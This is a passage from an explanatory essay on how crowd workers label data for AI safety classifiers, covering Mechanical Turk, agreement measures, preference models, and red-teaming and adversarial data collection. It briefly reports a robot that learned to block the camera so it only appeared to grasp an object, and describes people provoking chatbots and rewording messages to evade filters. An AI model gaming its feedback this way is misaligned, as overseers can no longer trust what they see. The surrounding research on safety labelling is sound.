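# Crowd-sourced human labels for training AI safety classifiers

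## How crowd-labelled safety data is made

A safety classifier is a model that classifies a piece of text, or a record of some behaviour, as harmful or not. Website operators use such models to find abusive comments, and AI companies use them to screen what people ask a chatbot and what the chatbot answers. Developers usually collect examples, ask people to judge each one, and train the model to classify new text the same way, rather than writing the decision rule themselves. The judgement recorded for each example, such as "harmful" or "not harmful", is a label, and anyone who assigns labels is an annotator.

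Many annotators are crowd workers, who find work on an open online platform and are usually paid by the task or by the hour. The person or organisation that posts the tasks and pays for them is called the requester. For about two decades the best-known platform of this kind was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon closed in September 2026. Other companies still supply crowd workers, and the steps of a labelling job have changed less than the companies that run it.

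### A labelling job from start to finish

In *Ex Machina* (2016), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon set out to find personal attacks in discussions among Wikipedia's editors. Wulczyn worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and the other two worked for Jigsaw, a unit of Google. They had 63 million English comments from 2004 to 2015, too many for people to read, so they planned to pay crowd workers to label a small part and have a classifier label the rest. They presented the work at a conference in 2017 and made the comments, labels and classifier public.

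Annotators saw a comment and the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" They could tick boxes for an attack on the person addressed, an attack on a third party, an attack that the comment only reported or quoted, another kind of attack, or no attack. The researchers had tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which annotators agreed most. Choosing by agreement is practical, but the wording that produces the most agreement may not be the one closest to what Wikipedia's policy forbids.

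Wulczyn and colleagues drew a random sample of 37,611 comments, and most annotators saw an attack in only 0.9% of them. This share is an estimate of the base rate, the proportion of examples that really are harmful. When the base rate is this low, random sampling is a poor way to collect harmful examples, because a thousand comments yield only about nine attacks. The researchers therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around each block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks. The combined dataset had 115,737 comments, of which 11.7% were attacks. Only about 340 of its roughly 13,500 attacks came from the random sample, so nearly all the attacks the classifier could learn from were by users whom moderators had already blocked.

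Once a requester has a question and a set of comments, they post the job on a crowdsourcing platform. Wulczyn and colleagues used CrowdFlower, but Amazon documented the equivalent steps on Mechanical Turk in more detail. A requester there split the project into small tasks, called Human Intelligence Tasks (HITs), that a worker could finish alone in a web browser. A project to categorise 10,000 images became 10,000 tasks, which hundreds of workers could work on at once. For each batch, the requester filled in a form with a title and description that workers could search, the reward for one answer, the number of workers who should answer each task, and how long a worker could hold a task before it went back to the pool. Nobody could answer the same task twice. Amazon expected workers to skip a task if they thought the reward was too small for the effort, so the reward also affected how fast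 answers came in and who gave them.

By default, every active worker could take every task. Requesters could restrict a task using what Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* calls qualifications. These included the worker's country or US state, the number of tasks that earlier requesters had approved, the percentage approved, and "Masters" status, which Amazon gave to workers with a long record of good work and charged extra for. Requesters could also define their own. The most relevant qualification for harmful material was the adult qualification, which limited a task to people who had confirmed that they were over 18 and willing to see offensive content. Amazon counted anyone with fewer than 100 submitted answers as having a 100% approval rate, so requiring a 95% rate let in every newcomer. Wulczyn and colleagues relied instead on gold questions, tasks whose answers they already knew,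 and removed annotators who got fewer than 70% of them right.

Once answers arrive, the requester decides whether to pay for them. On Mechanical Turk the requester had up to 30 days to approve or reject each answer, and an answer the requester ignored counted as approved. Amazon's *FAQs* gave three grounds for rejection: a wrong answer, an incomplete task, or a failure to follow the instructions. Amazon did not judge disputes, so a worker who objected could only write to the requester. A rejected worker lost the few cents at stake and, as CloudResearch's *Rejecting Workers* explains to requesters, also received a lower approval rating, which reduced the worker's chance of qualifying for later jobs.

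Krista Pawloski, who began on Mechanical Turk in 2008 and later worked there full time, wrote in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race* that requesters could deny that she or her colleagues had done a job and refuse payment without any consequence. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, lists mass rejections of finished work among the problems she helped people with. Both women were organisers for Turkopticon, a worker-run advocacy group, so they heard more from people with grievances than from people without. But Amazon's own rules support their main point, because they left the decision to the requester alone. The risk of rejection matters for the data as well as for the workers, because a worker who fears it has a reason to guess what the requester wants to hear on a question with no agreed answer,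 such as whether a sarcastic remark is an attack.

Researchers may discard some of the judgements they pay for. Wulczyn and colleagues removed judgements in which a worker had marked the same comment as both an attack and not an attack, and they dropped comments that most workers had flagged as not being in English. At least ten annotators judged every comment, and the 4,053 annotators made more than 1.1 million judgements in total, an average of about 285 each.

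Aggregation then combines the ten answers on each comment into one label that a model can learn from. The simplest method is to take the majority's answer. Wulczyn and colleagues also tried using the proportion, so a comment that seven of ten annotators called an attack was labelled 0.7 instead of 1, and this worked better.

The researchers divided the labelled comments into three parts, for training, tuning and testing the models. They turned each comment into counts of the words or short runs of characters in it, and fed the counts to two simple kinds of model, logistic regression and a small neural network. For each comment, the model outputs a probability *p* that the comment is an attack. If the label is *y*, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] as small as possible on average. A label of 1 pushes *p* towards 1, and for a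 label of 0.7 the quantity is smallest when *p* is exactly 0.7. Runs of characters worked better than whole words, probably because people often use unusual spellings when they insult each other online. Developers today usually start from a large language model already trained on huge amounts of text, but they still need labelled examples to train it to recognise what counts as harmful.

Wulczyn and colleagues tested the classifier by comparing it with people. They collected 20 judgements on each of 8,000 comments, treated ten of the judgements on each comment as the truth, and checked how well the other judgements and the classifier predicted it. Their first measure was the chance of ranking a random attack above a random harmless comment. A single annotator scored 88.5%, three annotators with pooled answers scored 95.5%, and the classifier scored 97.2%. On a second measure, which tested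 whether the score tracked the share of annotators who saw an attack, the classifier did better than three annotators but worse than five. They therefore concluded that running the model over all of Wikipedia was as good as having three crowd workers read every comment.

The classifier would be less useful to a moderator than that suggests. Someone must choose the score above which it flags a comment as an attack. At the threshold the researchers chose, 63% of the flagged comments were attacks, and the classifier found 63% of all attacks. In 10,000 ordinary comments, about 90 of them attacks, it would catch about 57 attacks, miss 33 and wrongly flag about 33 harmless comments. It wrongly flagged only 0.34% of harmless comments, but harmless comments are so numerous that these errors made up 37% of its flags. A comment counted as an attack if most of ten annotators called it one. The researchers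 conceded that they knew little about those annotators, who may have understood the term differently from the Wikipedia community.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

Requesters who collect several answers per example usually report how far the annotators agreed. The obvious figure, the percentage of examples on which two people gave the same answer, misleads badly when harm is rare. Suppose two workers, A and B, each read the same 1,000 comments:

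| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **A does not flag** | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Annotators A and B agree on 940 of 1,000 comments, or 94%. They both thought 20 were harmful and 920 were harmless. But of the 50 comments that A thought harmful, B thought only 20 were. Almost all of their agreement comes from comments that neither thought harmful.

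Kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, corrects for this by asking how often the two would have agreed by luck. Each of them flags 5% of the comments. If they did so at random, both would flag the same comment 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, and both would pass over the same comment 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

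kappa = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.035 / 0.095 ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The same 94% agreement would be far more impressive if each worker had flagged half the comments, because chance agreement would then be 50% and kappa would be 0.88.

Kappa in this form handles two annotators who have read the same examples. Wulczyn and colleagues had thousands of annotators, each of whom read a different selection, so they used Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that makes a similar correction but allows for missing labels. They got 0.45, and noted that other crowd studies of abusive comments had found similar values. Careless workers could produce a value like that, but so could a vague question or comments on which attentive people disagree. A requester cannot tell from alpha alone which of these is the cause.

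### Labels on one text and choices between two

The Wikipedia annotators judged one comment at a time, but companies that build chatbots often collect comparisons. An annotator reads a user's message and two responses, and picks the better or less harmful one. The developer uses many such choices to train a preference model, which scores any response for how good or how harmless it is. In the usual set-up, if response A has the score *a* and response B the score *b*, the model's predicted probability that an annotator will prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). This is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A leads by two points.

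The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. A preference model trained only on choices therefore has no natural score at which responses become harmful, and when an annotator picks the milder of two dangerous answers, the data doesn't record that both were dangerous. A safety classifier is trained on labels for single examples, so it does estimate whether a given text is harmful, and developers can use it to block harmful text. They use preference models mainly to steer a chatbot during training or to choose the best of several draft answers. An advantage of comparison is that people can often say which of two texts is worse without having decided what counts as harmful. Hiring, paying and checking annotators is much the same in both cases.

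### The rise and closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon built Mechanical Turk to help label data for its own shop, then launched it in 2005. The service is named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called it "artificial artificial intelligence". According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), Amazon's documentation listed more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries. That figure counted sign-ups from years before, and Amazon has not disclosed how many workers were still active at the end. Tasks typically paid a few cents. Pawloski cites a 2016 Pew Research Center study in which more than half of the workers earned less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

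The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* recounts how Amazon tried in 2018 to reposition Mechanical Turk as a source of training data by tying it to SageMaker, its suite of tools for building machine-learning models. Customers of SageMaker Ground Truth, a labelling tool, and Augmented AI, a service in which people review a model's outputs, could send their data straight to Mechanical Turk's workers. They could set a price per task and a number of workers per item, and Ground Truth merged the answers automatically.

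Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026, and in late August it announced that it would close the whole service. Kauffman reports that only a fraction of workers saw the banner announcing this, and that most of the workers she met heard the news from one another. The platform closed permanently on 30 September. According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), Ground Truth and Augmented AI customers could no longer use Mechanical Turk workers from that day. They could still use their own staff or a vendor's workforce. Requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject the last answers.

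Amazon gave no specific reason, writing in its notice only that it had made the decision "following an assessment". Pawloski told reporters that the company had neglected the platform for years while workers drifted to competitors, and some of those who stayed had begun to do the tasks with language models. Either could have contributed to the decision. A general fall in demand for human labelling is a less likely cause, since The Next Web describes that market as growing.

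### Who does the work now

Four kinds of supplier now do most of what Mechanical Turk used to do, and they differ in how directly a requester can reach the workers.

Research panels are the closest replacement. Prolific, the best known, keeps a pool of people who have signed up to take part in studies, and researchers can post tasks to them much as on Mechanical Turk. The main difference is that Prolific sets a minimum rate of pay. According to its *Underpaying studies*, researchers must pay at least £6 or $8 an hour, and the company recommends at least £9 or $12. Prolific calculates the hourly rate from the median time participants take. If a researcher offers $1 for a task expected to take five minutes, the expected rate is $12 an hour, but if the median participant takes ten minutes, the actual rate is $6, which is below the minimum. Prolific charges researchers a separate fee, and participants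 receive the full reward.

On freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr, workers advertise their skills, and the requester hires them individually at an agreed price. The requester vets workers by reading their profiles and past reviews, and can talk to each one throughout the job. This suits a small team that must learn complicated instructions, but it is a clumsy way to collect a minute of work from each of thousands of people.

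Managed vendors such as Scale AI and Appen take the requester's data and guidelines, recruit and supervise the annotators, and deliver finished labels. The Decoder reports that AI laboratories now tend to rely on specialised vendors like these, with vetted experts for difficult cases. The requester gains a trained workforce but loses much of its direct contact with the annotators, and may not know what they earn.

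Expert networks recruit people for their credentials. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes companies such as Mercor and Micro1 as labour middlemen that supply AI developers with programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists. Top rates reach $150 an hour or more, but Bianet stresses that these workers, too, can easily lose their place. The boundary between expert networks and managed vendors is blurred. The Decoder describes Surge AI as a vendor, while Bianet describes it as a talent broker.

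Fairwork, a research project, has tried to compare working conditions across these types by scoring platforms out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A score of ten means only that a company meets minimum standards. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New Oxford report sheds light on labour malpractices in the remote work* covers a round in which Prolific got five points, Appen three, Upwork two, Scale AI's platform Remotasks one, and Mechanical Turk none. Fairwork (2025) later assessed 16 platforms, again including these types. The scores measure how platforms treat workers, not whether better treatment produces better labels. Prolific asserts that it does, but has a commercial interest in that claim.

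The choice of supplier largely determines how many opinions a requester gets on each example. If each judgement on a Wikipedia comment takes ten seconds, the 1.16 million judgements in the personal-attacks data would need about 3,200 hours of work. Before fees, that would cost roughly $26,000 at Prolific's minimum rate and about $39,000 at its recommended rate. At $150 an hour it would cost $480,000, and the requester would probably settle for one or two opinions per comment instead of ten.

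## Labelling behaviour that written rules do not capture

A requester who buys 3,200 hours of other people's time to label comments is assuming that nobody could have written down the answers more cheaply. That is one of five assumptions behind crowd-labelled safety data. As premises of an argument, they are:

1. Written rules cannot adequately capture the behaviour.
2. The labelled examples cover what the classifier will meet.
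3. Workers' answers, after checking and combining, report their judgement accurately.
4. Theirs is the judgement that ought to count.
5. People without special training can recognise the behaviour, even in hard cases.

The conclusion that a developer who wants a safety classifier should train it on labels from crowd workers depends on all five premises. If premise 1 is false, the developer can write the rules down instead of paying for labels. The other four concern the quality of the labels, and any one of them can fail while the rest hold. Workers may perfectly label a set of examples that leaves out whole kinds of attack. They may have sound opinions but click at random because the pay is poor. They may report their opinions faithfully when someone else's opinion matters, such as that of the community being moderated. They may be good judges of insults but unable to tell whether a paragraph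 of chemistry is dangerous.

Whether premise 1 is true depends on what counts as a rule. A rule can be an instruction that a computer carries out without judgement, such as a list of banned words, or a policy in ordinary language that somebody has to interpret. Hardly anyone believes that a word list captures harassment, but it is much less clear whether a careful policy could.

### Judging a backflip

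In a well-known demonstration that behaviour can be easier to judge than to specify, Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. Normally a programmer writes the formula for the reward, but here a person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. The person could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them.

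A second model, which works like a preference model, learned from these choices to score each moment of a clip. The robot practised to raise its predicted score, which produced new clips for the person to compare, and the cycle repeated. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour at about four seconds each, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again.

The researchers also tried writing a reward by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the formula, which amounts to this:

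reward = backward rotation × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward movement)

OpenAI describes a backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify", which seems fair. Its researchers spent two hours writing a one-line rule that made a robot do backflips, but they thought the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip they had trained with human feedback, which took about an hour less. Because the written rule did produce backflips, the example is weaker evidence than its fame suggests that human labels capture behaviour written rules do not.

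A walking robot called Ant is a better example from the same experiments. Its standard reward formula included a bonus for staying upright, and the researchers asked human judges to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The human comparisons worked better than comparisons generated from the formula, though the researchers did only one training run with human judges. The judges seem to have applied the criterion more usefully, even though it was roughly the same as the one in the formula.

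*Preference Transformer* (2023) used 300 human comparisons to train a one-legged robot to do two backflips in a single jump. The obvious kind of reward formula, which scores each moment separately, cannot count the turns because they depend on the whole jump, and a robot trained on such a reward never learned the trick. A programmer could write a rotation counter but would first have to realise that one was needed, whereas a person comparing clips only has to notice which robot turned twice.

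Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons because they found these more consistent than scores. Lawyers seem to have the same difficulty with scores. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, describes an experiment in which attorneys judged answers of known quality. They recovered the correct order almost perfectly when they compared answers in pairs, but barely when they scored each answer against a written rubric. However, the experimenters had made each answer better or worse in all respects at once, which makes it easier to rank answers by overall impression. Real answers often deal well with one issue and miss another, and rubrics are designed to detect this.

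The researchers judged the backflip themselves, so it is not evidence about crowd workers. For the standard tasks, they hired contractors, gave them one or two sentences of instruction, and found their comparisons typically only slightly less effective than error-free ones. Judging is also easy only when the judge can see what happened. In another of OpenAI's tasks, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it.

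### Anthropic's data on harm

It is much harder to write a formula for harm in conversation than for a backflip. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, argued that human feedback is most advantageous where people's intuitions are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". They tested this idea by asking crowd workers about harm without defining it.

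Workers chatted with a language model that offered two responses at every turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for advice or help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, which is called red-teaming, and chose the *more* harmful response. They might ask for help with a bank robbery, for example, or try to get the model to use toxic language. Anthropic let them decide for themselves what counted as harmful. The base dataset, which Anthropic collected with its earliest model, had about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, typically about four per conversation.

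Anthropic selected workers for the quality of their writing rather than the accuracy of their labels, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. It first invited US-based Mechanical Turk workers with the Masters qualification. About 20 of them produced about 80% of the data, so Anthropic read samples of their conversations and kept the workers whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. It later hired others through Upwork and ended up with about 30 "select" workers, whom it consulted daily. A larger, less closely vetted group of Mechanical Turk workers mainly did red-teaming.

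Gold questions did not fit this design, because every conversation was different and the models kept changing. Bai and colleagues tried having workers review one another's conversations instead. Workers who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores, because choosing between two responses gets harder as the conversation gets more sophisticated. Filtering by agreement would have penalised some of the most useful workers.

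When the researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, that is a kappa of about 0.26. Some of the disagreement was presumably over responses that were about equally good, but this should explain only part of it, because Anthropic had already dropped comparisons on which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. For the remaining disagreements, nobody could tell whose answer was wrong, because there was no definition to check it against.

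The labels were still useful. Anthropic's largest preference model, which learned from the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, probably because random errors tend to cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons. The model also picked the better response in 86% of a separate set of comparisons built to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

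The data also helped with the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, which would be hard to settle with written rules. A preference model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse was also true, since the most helpful answer to someone planning a bank robbery is a harmful one. A model trained on both sets of choices learned to favour help in ordinary cases and polite refusal in harmful ones, without anyone having to specify how to weigh help against harm.

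Errors in a consistent direction do not cancel out. Workers often preferred responses containing dead web links, even though Anthropic's longer instructions for the helpfulness task warned that the model frequently invented websites. The preference model had a similar weakness. In its three most confident mistakes on the separate test, it rated a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. Dead links are also a small counterexample to premise 1, since a program can check the rule "every link must work" in seconds.

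### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried nearly the opposite approach in the same year. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained a chatbot called Sparrow and divided good behaviour into 23 short rules. One rule banned threatening statements, and another banned financial advice except in answer to general questions about investment. The researchers drew on published classifications of harm and consulted a legal expert about the rules on professional advice. A participant saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and recorded whether it had.

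To find out whether this worked better than asking about harm in general, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations with an earlier version of the chatbot. In about half, participants tried to make it break a specific rule. In the rest, they tried to make it say anything harmful, with the specific rules listed as examples. Other participants then rated the conversations against each specific rule and a general rule forbidding harmful statements.

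Labellers agreed more when the rules were specific. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 for whether it had broken the general one. Specific rules also produced a better classifier. A model that considered each rule separately had an 85% chance of ranking a random violation above a random acceptable conversation, compared with 77% for a model that learned only whether the chatbot had broken any rule. The rule-by-rule model still reached 81% with half the training data.

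The test favoured the rules, however, because both classifiers had to predict whether the chatbot had broken a rule. A conversation that was harmful in a way no rule mentioned counted as safe. Among 566 conversations in which participants tried to elicit harm in general, at least 19, or about 3%, contained a harm that no specific rule covered. All of these involved dangerous information or misinformation.

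DeepMind could have written new rules for those cases, but it found them only because it also asked the vague question. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that draws new criteria from comparisons between responses while a model is training, instead of fixing the criteria in advance. On tests of general ability, this did up to eight percentage points better than training on human-written criteria alone. The tests did not measure safety, but the result suggests that people leave things out when they write criteria, and that comparing responses is a good way to find what is missing.

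More rules also mean more work for annotators. Glaese and colleagues thought a person can keep only a handful of rules in mind, and they never asked anyone to judge a conversation against more than five. Checking one conversation against all 23 rules would take at least five sittings. They also expected their classifier to need further work before it could handle hundreds of rules.

The rules also did not remove the need for judgement. Someone still had to decide whether a remark counted as a threat or a stereotype. DeepMind also continued to ask participants which response they thought was best overall, without giving them a rule. When its researchers discussed one of Sparrow's replies, a colleague corrected one researcher's misreading, and a fourth person then noticed a flaw the others had missed.

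### Descriptive and prescriptive labelling

Anthropic's and DeepMind's approaches correspond to a distinction that Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues had already drawn in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own judgement without detailed rules, much as they would in an opinion survey. In prescriptive labelling, they apply a written policy whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a company enforcing its own rules needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues recommend choosing one deliberately. Otherwise, they argue, the data will be neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of any policy.

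They illustrated the difference by paying 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the UK at least £16 an hour to label Twitter posts as hateful or not. Three groups of 20 labelled the same 200 posts. The researchers had picked posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, so disagreement was likely.

| Group | Question and guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Does the annotator personally feel the post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
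| Prescriptive | Does the post meet the criteria? Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does the post meet the criteria? A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group's definition covered abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to it. Workers who read this definition agreed with each other no more than workers who simply gave their opinion. Only the detailed guidelines improved agreement, and they improved it greatly. Ordinary crowd workers applied a long policy consistently to posts that had divided earlier annotators, which counts against reading premise 1 to mean that written rules are futile.

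High agreement does not show that a policy is good, since annotators would agree almost perfectly on a policy that banned every post containing the letter Q. Röttger and colleagues accept that requesters can approach complete guidelines but never reach them, and that annotators have to use their own judgement where there are gaps. An unclear policy is therefore one source of disagreement among annotators. Even a narrow concept needs some definition. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote a definition of "injury" for its annotators.

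### Facts and violations

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that splitting a policy into factual questions gives different answers from asking workers directly whether content breaks the rule. A developer might split a policy this way to remove the judgement from labelling. Workers would report only what they saw, such as whether a comment contained obscene language, and a program would work out whether it broke the rule.

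Researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments on a forum. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Mechanical Turk workers looked at 2,000 images or comments for each code. One group said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code. If a worker ticked any of the three, the researchers counted that as a violation. Another group read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then ticked the features that explained their answer. Twenty people in each group judged every item.

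Workers who answered the factual questions produced more violations, even though the two procedures should logically give the same result, because an item breaks the code exactly when it has one of the features. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than eight points for clothing and comments. The difference was statistically significant for 38% of individual meals but only 3.5% of individual comments. Comments are the case closest to a safety classifier, so the headline results probably overstate the problem for safety classifiers.

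The two groups might have answered differently because only one knew what the judgement was for. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore asked a third group the factual questions after telling them the context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school. The gap remained. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when deciding whether to accuse someone of breaking a rule, because a mistake could harm that person in a way that a mistake about whether a skirt is short would not.

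The researchers then trained classifiers on each kind of label and tested how well they predicted workers' direct judgements of violation. Classifiers trained on the factual answers were less accurate on all four codes and wrongly flagged more items as violations. The drop in accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20–40% of the labels or discarding 50–95% of the training data. On the forum comments, asking workers directly about violations improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from switching to a larger model, although results for comments varied a good deal between training runs.

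Balagopalan and colleagues call the factual answers "descriptive", but they use the word differently from Röttger and colleagues. In the Balagopalan experiment, the workers who judged violations had a written code to apply, so they were doing something close to prescriptive labelling. The experiment is evidence against going further and reducing a policy to a checklist, with a program deciding whether it was violated. The result supports premise 1 only if people's lenient judgements are the right target. A landlord who wants to exclude every large dog, including borderline cases, may prefer the checklist.

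### A slur in a history lesson

Suppose a teacher posts a worksheet quoting a 1930s newspaper editorial that uses a slur for immigrants, and asks pupils why the editor chose that word. Most people would call this education. A program with a list of banned words would flag both the worksheet and a message in which a pupil used the same word to insult a classmate. Taking the word off the list would let both through.

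Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Exempting words inside quotation marks is not a reliable way to separate the two, because people writing informally often leave the marks out, and someone who wants to insult a classmate can add them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the models of the time mistook mention for use in replies that repeated hateful claims in order to rebut them. Perspective, a widely used classifier, flagged about 20% of these replies as toxic, and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified about 9% as hateful. Errors fell when the researchers explained the distinction in the model's instructions. Those models are now old, but the improvement shows that some of what looks like intuition can be put into words.

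A written policy can easily handle the worksheet by prohibiting slurs except where someone quotes them to teach, report or condemn. The exception is harder to apply. Another account might post one such editorial every day under the title "History lesson", without comment, and the annotator must then decide whether this is really teaching. That question is narrower than whether the post is harmful, but it still takes judgement. If the policy's author then requires commentary, the account's owner can add a sentence of it. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues for keeping people in the process because moderation in general depends on context, time and intention.

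Free judgement works better for the daily editorials because nobody has to foresee them. Annotators can judge what the account's owner is doing, as long as the requester shows them more than one post. But if three of ten annotators mark the original worksheet as harmful, the requester cannot tell why from the labels. They may have seen the slur and stopped reading, or they may believe that schools should blank the word out. The teacher who asks why the worksheet disappeared will get no reason. *SoK* raises a similar objection to comparisons between legal answers, which rank a candidate without explaining the grade.

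As an intermediate solution, courts decide new cases by comparing them with old ones. *Case as Judge* (2026) applies this method to moderation. Its system stores decided cases, and moderators relabel them when a platform changes its policy. The approach is partly motivated by the fact that small changes in a policy's wording can alter a language model's decisions about the same content. Somebody still has to decide the first cases, but a store of cases would let a requester record that the worksheet is acceptable and the daily editorials are not, without writing a rule that separates them.

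### How far premise 1 holds

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. They then compared how well models flagged posts when given written rules or examples of past decisions. They measured F1, which is high only when a classifier finds most of the harmful posts and rarely flags harmless ones. On 1,000 random Bluesky posts, the best model scored 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with the examples. Adding detailed rules and exceptions made the most difference, roughly halving the number of posts that models flagged and raising F1 by up to 25%.

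Only 27 of the random posts were harmful, so a difference of 0.01 is not meaningful. Neither method was close to perfect. With the full policy, the best model found about 18 of the 27 and wrongly flagged about 15 others. When two models disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable, one tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions, which is the same problem as with the worksheet. Majumdar and colleagues could measure this only because they had labelled 4,000 posts themselves. Two of them judged each post under Bluesky's categories, and a third settled disagreements. The first two's agreement had a kappa of 0.81.

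Writing long policies is also becoming easier. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) had a language model search the web and draft moderation policies from a short description. Small models moderated better with these drafts than with a one-sentence definition or a few examples, and in several domains the drafts came close to expert-written policies.

Premise 1 is therefore true of most rules that a program could carry out without judgement, apart from simple checks like the one for dead links, but it is false if it means that a written policy cannot capture most of what a developer wants. Detailed guidelines raised kappa from 0.20 to 0.78 on difficult posts, and DeepMind trained better classifiers on less data by using specific rules. Judgement is still needed to interpret the policy in hard cases, notice unforeseen harms, and supply the labels that show whether the policy works.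 But it does not follow from premise 1 that crowd workers must provide that judgement, especially now that language models can apply a written policy themselves.

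## Getting varied examples of harmful behaviour

A developer needs examples to train and test the classifier on, whether people or language models apply the policy. Premise 2 is that these examples cover the kinds of input the classifier will receive. Developers usually call this diversity, but they use the word for three different things. The examples can vary in topic and wording, so that they cover many kinds of harm expressed in many ways. They can vary in difficulty, so that some harmful examples are hard to recognise and some harmless ones look harmful. They can also be written or labelled by many different people.

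A dataset can be varied in one way but not in others. Ten thousand insults on ten thousand subjects would be varied in topic, but if each contained a swear word, a list of swear words would catch them all. Variety of people matters mainly for premise 4, which is about whose judgement should count. It matters for coverage only because each person tends to write in one way.

Coverage also depends on who sends the messages. Most people who use a website or chatbot are not trying to get past a filter, so their messages resemble past traffic. Someone who is trying will reword a message until it gets through, and past traffic contains no rewordings aimed at a classifier that did not yet exist.

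### Why random samples are not enough

So few Wikipedia comments are attacks that Wulczyn and colleagues would have had to label about 111,000 random comments to find 1,000 attacks. That is nearly as many comments as they labelled for the whole project.

Harm is also rare in fiction. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research describe a classifier that detects injuries in short passages of stories. Of 100,033 passages not selected for violence, 2.4% contained a new injury. They used search rules to raise the share to 10% in their training data. One rule matched passages that had "sliced" near a weapon such as a sword and did not mention food such as bread.

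Searching takes little effort, but it finds only what the searcher has thought of. For example, a rule that looks for slicing will miss a poisoning. Similarly, Wulczyn and colleagues took comments from blocked users, so their sample depended on what moderators had noticed. Researchers can instead ask crowd workers to write harmful messages or to provoke a chatbot into producing them. Nearly every task then yields something useful, but workers who can write whatever they like tend to write obvious abuse.

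### Build it Break it Fix it

Adversarial collection gives people a reason to write varied examples. The requester asks them for examples that the current model gets wrong, and then trains on those examples. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), most of them at Facebook's AI laboratory, tried this on offensive messages in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. They adapted the method from one for writing secure software.

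The researchers first built a classifier from BERT, a language model of the time, and trained it on a later version of the Wikipedia data. Crowd workers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. The instructions described a message as offensive if it was not "ok to send in a friendly conversation" with a new online acquaintance. The researchers chose this wording to avoid imposing their own definition, so the labels are descriptive.

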